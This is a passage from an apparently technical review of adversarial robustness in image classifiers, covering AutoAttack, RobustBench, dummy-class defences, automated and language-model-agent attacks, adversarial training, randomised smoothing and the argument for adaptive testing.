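Here $z_y$ is the score of the right class, $z_w$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the right class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is $(7-10)/(10-4)=-0.5$. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the loss is still −0.5, but the other classes' probabilities become too small for the computer to store. The denominator uses the third-highest score because the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

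#### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines these parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point. It also tries nine wrong classes.
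- Square Attack, a query attack that uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test set, averaging their results gives 50% accuracy, even though an attacker who uses both can fool the model on every image.

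Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of them on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. Each model is named after its designers.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
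| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other. The other rows show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. The cross-entropy attack barely affects Atzmon's model, because almost all of its gradients are zero. FAB fools Xiao's model on no extra images, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is the most effective attack on it.

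AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used a far more computationally demanding version of PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models by averaging over the randomness, and got a lower figure than reported for all nine.

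AutoAttack's developers recommend it as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Its component attacks aren't equally useful today. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of them, FAB, because it posed no threat to the models tested, which include several top-ranked models on RobustBench.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to keep a continuously updated record of which defences work. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on volunteers to attack published defences, but they did so too rarely. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model by default, and adds the results of other attacks if they lower the model's accuracy further.

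On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboards, an attacker may change an image by up to 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity limit is also 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacker knows the whole model. Separate leaderboards cover ordinary image corruption, such as fog, with no attacker involved.

#### Which defences can enter

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

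- Its output has a gradient with respect to the input that isn't generally zero. This rules out defences that depend on rounding pixels.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The conditions exclude the kinds of defence that most often mask gradients. Croce and colleagues considered BPDA and EOT but concluded that BPDA is hard to standardise and EOT may not be enough for random defences. They acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence could break one of them. DiffPure, for example, is excluded because it is random, and Sabre's rounding would have ruled out its second and third versions.

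DeepFense doesn't fit RobustBench for a more basic reason. The benchmark tests functions that give every image a score for each class, so a model can't refuse to answer. Someone could add "rejected" as an eleventh class on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack would then count every rejected image as misclassified, so the detector could only lower the score. If rejections counted as successes for the defence instead, a model that rejected every image would get a perfect score. A benchmark for detectors would need to fix a false positive rate or use Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection.

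DeepFense's input defenders also choose dictionary entries one at a time in a loop, which probably breaks the third condition. The latent defenders are ordinary deterministic networks, so a tester could at least attack their distance scores with APGD and a suitable loss.

#### The current leaders

Croce and colleagues listed these leaders on the project's software page in May 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
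|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists the same leaders for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity. Networks without a defence score 0% robust accuracy at every budget on both datasets. The best CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity had 66.56% robust accuracy in 2021, so the record rose by about seven percentage points in three years and then stopped rising. This could mean that progress has slowed or that fewer people are submitting models.

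Small differences in rank mean little. RobustBench's instructions specify 5,000 ImageNet images, so the leading ImageNet model is six images ahead of the second-placed model, which scores 59.56%.

The leaderboard also shows clean accuracy, but not how much a defence reduces it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 percentage points below that of the best undefended model and 7.6 points below that of an undefended network of similar design. The 7.6-point gap is the better estimate of the loss due to the defence, but it is rough because about half of the matches across all the datasets use a related design instead of the same one.

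### How a fixed test can mislead

If designers try many ideas and keep the ones that raise their score on a public test, they will keep some that make the model more robust and some that only make AutoAttack fail, even if nobody is cheating.

RobustBench includes a check for such cases. Gradient attacks should normally do better than Square Attack, so AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check because of Xiao's model, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

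A smaller error affects the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, MeanSparse. It takes the leading network, already trained, and adds a step that removes small variations in its features. MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but 73.10% when the attacker uses APGD with BPDA to get around the added step. The original network has 73.71%, so the step lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, although the AutoAttack result suggests a gain of 1.6.

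The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% with BPDA, compared with 42.66% for the original network. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known figure, so these corrections put MeanSparse second on both datasets. But Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures, and in July 2026 still named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

#### Dummy classes

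The errors are much larger for dummy-class defences, which are newer. Ordinary adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. A dummy-class defence tries to avoid this by giving the network two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy, so that a clean image and its attacked version no longer need the same output. During training, the network learns to label clean images of a 3 as "3" and attacked ones as "dummy 3". In use, either output counts as a 3.

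Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed in March 2026 that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of these defences. AutoAttack tries to push the right class's score below the highest other score. Suppose it alters an image so that "3" scores 1, "dummy 3" scores 7 and "8" scores 3. By AutoAttack's measure the attack has worked, because "3" no longer has the highest score. But the defence turns "dummy 3" back into 3, so the answer is still right. For $K$ real classes, with the dummy for class $y$ at position $y+K$, the attacker actually needs

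$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i.$$

In the example, the left side is 7 and the right side is 3, so the attack still has some way to go.

DAWA attacks both outputs at once. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy with the scores rescaled to avoid rounding errors, and $c$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. If the two outputs have equal scores, each gets half the weight. In the example above, with $c=2$, almost all of it goes to "dummy 3", which is the output that now protects the image.

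Yu and colleagues tested dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
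| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD adversarial training | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |

One of the paper's charts gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the defence in the first row, instead of 58.61% and 29.52%, but both pairs show a drop of about 30 percentage points.

The defence in the first row seems to have gained clean accuracy by giving up robustness. RobustBench includes a network of similar size, trained with a fast form of adversarial training that needs little compute. That network has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy, well above the first-row defence's 29.52%.

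Yu and colleagues say dummy classes strategically exploit AutoAttack's weakness. The designers' paper presents them as a way around the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is an ordinary research goal. RobustBench's entry conditions probably wouldn't have excluded the defence, because it has useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. The attack has the wrong objective, as in the designers' test of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training.

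A simpler fix might be to take the higher score in each pair and run AutoAttack on the ten results. Yu and colleagues say that attacking the combined output isn't enough, but they don't give figures for AutoAttack used this way. The closest comparison is a version of DAWA that attacks only the higher-scoring output of the pair at each step. It was weaker than the version with smooth weights.

### Testing the evaluation

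Since any fixed attack can fail, researchers have also developed ways to check whether an evaluation can be trusted. The best known is a checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Designers who follow it state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, try adaptive attacks, check that their attacks have converged, and release their code and trained models. The checklist also lists warning signs of gradient masking.

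The adaptive test of DeepFense came out before the checklist, but it would have fallen short on two points, the perturbation budget and convergence.

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor evaluations. A checklist leaves choices to the person filling it in, who can tick the box for running an adaptive attack even if the attack used a bad loss function.

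In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) turned some of this advice into automatic measurements. They compute six indicators from the record of an attack's run and link each to a kind of failure and a suggested fix. For example, one detects missing gradients, and another detects a search that stopped while the loss was still improving.

Another check catches silent successes, in which an attack finds an adversarial input but is recorded as a failure. Suppose PGD finds an adversarial input at step 40 but continues to step 100 and ends on an image that the model labels correctly. If the software returns only the final image, the tester records a failure. Keeping the best image from the whole run fixes this.

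#### Planting an adversarial input

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The tester changes the model so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial version within the budget, then runs the same attack on the changed model. If the attack often fails there, its failure on the original model isn't good evidence of robustness.

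To plant the adversarial input, the tester starts with an image and samples altered versions of it. Most lie well inside the budget, and at least one lies at its edge. The tester keeps all the network's layers except the last, and trains a new two-class output layer to separate the versions at the edge from the others. Those at the edge are then adversarial inputs by construction. The tester also tries random changes, because an attack's success is weak evidence of its strength if guessing would also find an adversarial input.

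Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences. The original evaluations of 11 failed it, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed it. Zhang and colleagues later used the same idea to check the original attack on the multi-resolution ensemble.

The test gives good evidence about whether an attack can search through a network's layers, but less about whether the attack has the right objective. For example, replacing the last layer of a dummy-class defence would remove the dummy outputs, so AutoAttack might find the planted inputs easily and still fail on the original model. A tester would need to plant an adversarial input while keeping the dummy classes.

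### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences in 2020 and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. No single strategy had worked against all 13, and each attack had needed careful tuning. If they were right, a public benchmark would always need people to check its most surprising results.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues have since automated parts of the design of adaptive attacks, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They observed that people who design these attacks reuse many of the same components. Their program searches over attack settings, loss functions and changes to the network, such as replacing a step that has no gradient. They tried it on more than 20 defences, and on ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack.

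*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to build an attack ensemble from AutoAttack's four attacks, which Croce and Hein had combined by hand.

Both programs can search only the options their designers gave them, so neither would have produced DAWA's loss unless someone had already thought of treating two outputs as one class. But for a defence that fails because of a poor step size or a masked gradient, such a search could replace much of an expert's work.

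*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a tool that automates the search for warning signs, and reports that it detected 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The result would be more useful alongside the false alarm rate on models that don't mask their gradients.

*Auto-ART* also uses a quick score to rank models before the full attack. On ten models, this ranking largely agreed with AutoAttack's (rank correlation 0.82), and the screening was about 30 times faster. That agreement is useful only where AutoAttack's own results are correct. *Auto-ART*'s reference data also contains at least one error. It lists a WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 at 64.58% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues list that network at 60.73% and give the higher figure to a much larger network from the same 2021 paper.

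#### Language models as attackers

Language models could automate the part that these programs leave out, because they can read a defence's paper and code and work out what it depends on. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether a language-model agent, a system that writes and runs code with little or no human help, can break published defences against adversarial images.

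The benchmark includes both real defences, in researchers' original code, and simpler ones of the kind found in teaching exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. An agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. Research code is often long, old and badly documented, so an agent may fail before it designs an attack. A high score on the exercises is therefore a poor guide to performance against real defences.

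An agent broke about a fifth of the real defences by itself, which counts against the strongest reading of the 2020 claim. The results support a weaker version, that automation wasn't yet reliable. It may be more reliable now, because coding agents have improved a great deal since these results from early 2025. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues successfully used automated attacks against defences for language models, but people had designed those attacks and adapted them to each defence.

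For now, an agent's success at breaking a defence is much more informative than its failure. If the agent fails, the defence may be robust, but the agent may also have misread the code or picked the wrong objective, as human testers have.

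## Adversarial training and certified defences

Evidence that a defence is robust is stronger when many people have attacked that kind of defence over several years with improving methods. Adversarial training has been attacked this way since 2017, and good versions have typically lost a few percentage points of measured robust accuracy rather than falling to zero. For example, AutoAttack lowered the figure from 47.04% to 44.04% for one CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues.

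Each certified defence comes with a proof, so a stronger attack can't lower its certified figure unless the proof or the code contains a mistake. But a defence of either kind can hold up against new attacks without protecting most inputs. An attacker can still fool that CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images.

### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the min-max problem behind adversarial training as

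$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of images and their labels. If a developer could solve the inner maximisation exactly, a loss near zero would guarantee that no change within the budget works. PGD only approximates the solution, so in practice there is no such guarantee.

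For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. In each training step, the developer takes a batch of images and moves every pixel to a random value within 8 of the original. PGD then takes seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 100, for example, must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103. If raising the pixel increases the loss, the first two steps move it to 105 and 107, and the third stops at the limit of 108. Later steps may move it back down, because the gradient changes as the other pixels move. The developer then computes the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. The next time the same image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated network.

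This last adjustment might not reduce the worst-case loss, since changing $\theta$ also changes which $\delta$ is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the steady fall they observed in the loss on attacked images during training.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGS at larger budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow set of changes that FGS produces but had no robustness against PGD. N-FGSM, a newer one-step method, does much better but can also fail at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it nearly matched training with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with robust accuracy of 22.68% against 23.78%. At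 32/255, its robust accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training.

Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images.

### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure the computation in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network. An ordinary training step costs about three, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the parameters. Their adversarial training step costs 27:

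- Ten PGD steps take two passes each, because the attack needs only the gradient for the pixels.
- The attack also needs one pass on the unaltered images.
- The final update takes six, because its loss compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images.

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation per step as standard training, and it works best with larger networks and more data, which increase the computation further.

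Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss tends to grow with the difficulty of the task. In Bunzel's comparison with undefended networks of similar design, the average loss was 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L2, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain, because it falls to 14.0 for the ten models with an exact match.

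Adversarial training may also reduce privacy by making networks reveal more about their training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. Across several defences against these attacks, each percentage point of protection came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change. When they deliberately made a network less robust by reversing the updates of adversarial training, the reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, most of the evidence comes from making networks less robust.

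The protection also depends on the attacker making the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's budget went slightly above that. They found that the network resisted L2 changes well, but they tested this only with PGD, so masked gradients may partly explain the result. *Auto-ART* reports that the worst-case gap between different distances averaged 23.5 percentage points across ten models. That figure deserves only modest weight because of the errors in the paper's reference data, but training against a single kind of change would be expected to produce a large gap.

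*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) lists much the same limits and adds that adversarial training scales poorly with model size. Larger networks do become more robust, but each further gain takes a lot of computation.

### More data and larger networks

If Tramèr is right that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers, more training images should help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers have used generative models to make more. By 2023 some trained on as many as 50 million synthetic images, and the best robust accuracy had reached 71.07%.

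Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted the loss under attack to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

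where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The last term, $E'$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Better synthetic images reduce it, but some remains even at an FID of zero.

The fitted exponents imply that a developer with good synthetic data and 100 times the computation should make the network about nine times larger and use about eleven times as many images. By this standard, earlier networks were too large. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network that scored 71.59%, using the same computation as an earlier 267-million-parameter network that scored 70.69%. Their largest run used 300 million different synthetic images and reached 73.71%, which is still the CIFAR-10 record. Another network, trained on synthetic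 images alone, reached 71.7%.

#### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times more than the little over $10^{21}$ used in their record run. This would take 25,000 data-centre GPUs about 3,000 years.

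They think the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer match their labels. To test this, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they either clearly showed the wrong class or no longer showed anything recognisable. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

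The predicted ceiling closely matches the human figure, but this may be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted one network, and attacking another would have produced different images. Participants also found some images hard before any attack. Their accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions was therefore between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, so perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The prediction also extends a fitted curve far beyond the amount of computation anyone has tried. A budget of 8/255 is probably too large for some CIFAR-10 images, but the ceiling could easily be several points higher or lower than 90%.

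Newer gains have often come from additions to smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component that strengthens some of a network's internal values and weakens others. The component raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 percentage points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. It needs to be tested against an attack such as BPDA before anyone relies on this result, because MeanSparse also modifies internal values and its apparent gain disappeared under BPDA.

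### Randomised smoothing

Proving that a large network is robust is difficult. Exact methods determine whether any change within the budget alters the label, but by 2019 they had worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify an image that is safe. Some of them calculate a range that each layer's values must stay within. Conservative methods had not worked on ImageNet by then either.

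Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by using the network to build a new classifier that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

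Suppose $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image of a 3 as "3". An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so $f$ should still label most of the copies "3".

To turn this into a proof, Cohen and colleagues consider the worst network that fits the known facts. All they assume is that $f$ returns the right label on at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The attacker would gain most if $f$ gave the wrong label to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so this boundary lies a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the shift,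 the share of copies with the right label is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so the right label still wins. If no other label has a share above $p_B$, the general result is that the label can't change within an L2 radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.25\times2.56=0.64$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so the noise has a typical L2 length of $0.5\times\sqrt{3072}=27.7$, more than 40 times the certified radius.

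More noise increases $R$ if the network's accuracy on noisy copies stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, so developers normally train $f$ on noisy images. The proof does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to a network of any size.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because some network with the same values would fail just outside the certified radius, though the actual network may well be robust further out.

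#### Sampling and confidence

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to count how often that label appears. From that count they calculate a lower bound for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and set $p_B$ to one minus that bound. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure gives no answer.

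A smaller sample gives a smaller certified radius. If 90 of 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.775, and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is at most about 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one GPU. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an operator who certifies a million images could expect up to 1,000 wrong certificates.

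A service that needs only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues could classify an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the system returned no label for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can make this outcome much more common without leaving the certified radius, by altering the image until the two most frequent labels occur almost equally often.

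#### What the certificate doesn't cover

A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within a certified radius, but that label may be wrong. If the network consistently misclassifies a particular 3 as an 8, the smoothed classifier can certify "8". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both the right label and a certified radius of at least a given size.

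The guarantee also applies only to changes that are small in L2. Rotating an image or moving it a few pixels sideways can produce a large L2 change that people hardly notice. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the standard L-infinity budget, gives an L2 length of 1.74. The radius of 0.64 in the example covers an L-infinity budget of only about 3/255. At $\sigma=0.5$, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require the network to mislabel at most about one in 4,000 noisy copies, and 10,000 samples would be too few to show that it does. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes more generally that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

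### Recent certified accuracy

Much of the improvement since 2019 has come from putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove most of the noise from each copy. The classifier then receives something closer to an ordinary image. The components resemble those in DiffPure, but here a proof covers the combined system. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with the remaining difference between denoised and ordinary images. The table compares its ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues.

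| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 0% |

Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius, while the 2025 column comes from a single noise level, so the zeros don't mean that the newer method is worse at large radii. The sampling limit at $\sigma=0.5$ would produce a sudden drop between radii of 1.5 and 2.0.

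*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by letting the noise level vary between images. It reports strong results at both small and large radii with only a little extra computation, though the baseline already requires a lot. The paper's ImageNet system uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and it processes 10,000 noisy copies of an image to certify it.

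These ImageNet figures can't be compared directly with the leading adversarially trained model's score of 59.68%. That score was measured under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which on a standard 224-by-224 image allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, far beyond any radius in the table.

On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It also reports certifying images almost ten times faster. These radii are measured in L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. A change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only a quarter of a grey level, so the guarantee is much weaker than an L2 guarantee with the same radius. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation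 around each image, so its certificates are as strict as those of Cohen and colleagues only if they account for the approximation error.

In 2021, Tramèr cited a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 images for L-infinity changes of 4/255. Adversarial training had achieved, without a proof, about twice that accuracy for changes of the same size.

### How DeepFense compares

The table compares these defences with DeepFense's version with 16 latent defenders. The running costs assume networks of the same size.

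| Defence | Guarantee | Cost of training | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None, but results have held up under outside attacks | About nine times ordinary training per step | One run of the network |
| Randomised smoothing | Label is stable within an L2 radius, with 99.9% confidence | Ordinary training on noisy images, or a separate denoiser | About 100 runs for a label, 10,000 to 100,000 for a certificate |
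| DeepFense | None, and no published outside attacks | Further training of 16 copies, one after another | About 17 runs |

Adversarial training adds most of its computation before deployment, while DeepFense's grows with use. Adversarial training adds about 24 forward passes for each image processed in training, and DeepFense's 16 defenders add 16 passes for each input in use. If both networks are the same size, and training the defenders is not counted, DeepFense requires more added computation once the service has handled more than 1.5 inputs for every training image processed. DeepFense might still require less for a service that has few inputs or can't retrain its network from scratch.

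On MNIST, adversarial training also causes far fewer errors on legitimate inputs than DeepFense does. Mądry and colleagues' network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, while DeepFense with 16 defenders wrongly flagged at least 8.4% of legitimate digits. Mądry and colleagues' network had 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. DeepFense's results under attack can't be compared with this figure because the attack on it has no stated budget. DeepFense also comes with no proof of robustness and has had much less outside testing.

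## Whether a defence must withstand an attacker who knows it

Researchers have broken many defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, but attackers outside research may never design one. Some researchers conclude that there is almost no evidence a defence works if it hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks. Others think it is still worth stopping less informed attackers, since they are probably the majority.

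### The argument for adaptive tests

The argument has three premises:

1. A security claim is about attackers who respond to the defence.
2. Attackers can learn how a defence works, or approximate it well enough.
3. A defence that fails against an informed attacker in a test will probably fail in use.

If all three are true, nobody has shown that a defence works until someone has tested it adaptively. A defence without such a test might still be sound, but there is no good evidence either way.

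Security differs from ordinary reliability because attackers can adapt to a defence. Fog doesn't change when a carmaker improves its cameras, but someone who profits from fooling the cameras may well change their methods. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as a question of who moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of their inputs and train a detector on them. If the defender moves first, attackers can choose inputs that evade the detector. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had mostly done well when the attacker moved first, then failed when the defender did.

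In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 paper with the evaluation checklist, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had tested the ten detectors against such an attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. The 2019 paper says they regret not making this clear and asks researchers to stop citing their work to justify such tests.

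Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to reliability research, where there may be no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it. Reliability is a weaker reason for adaptive tests, because a search can also find failures that would practically never happen by chance.

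The third premise, and the most disputed, is that people who attack real systems have the access, skill and motive to do roughly what researchers do.

### Which secrets a defender may keep

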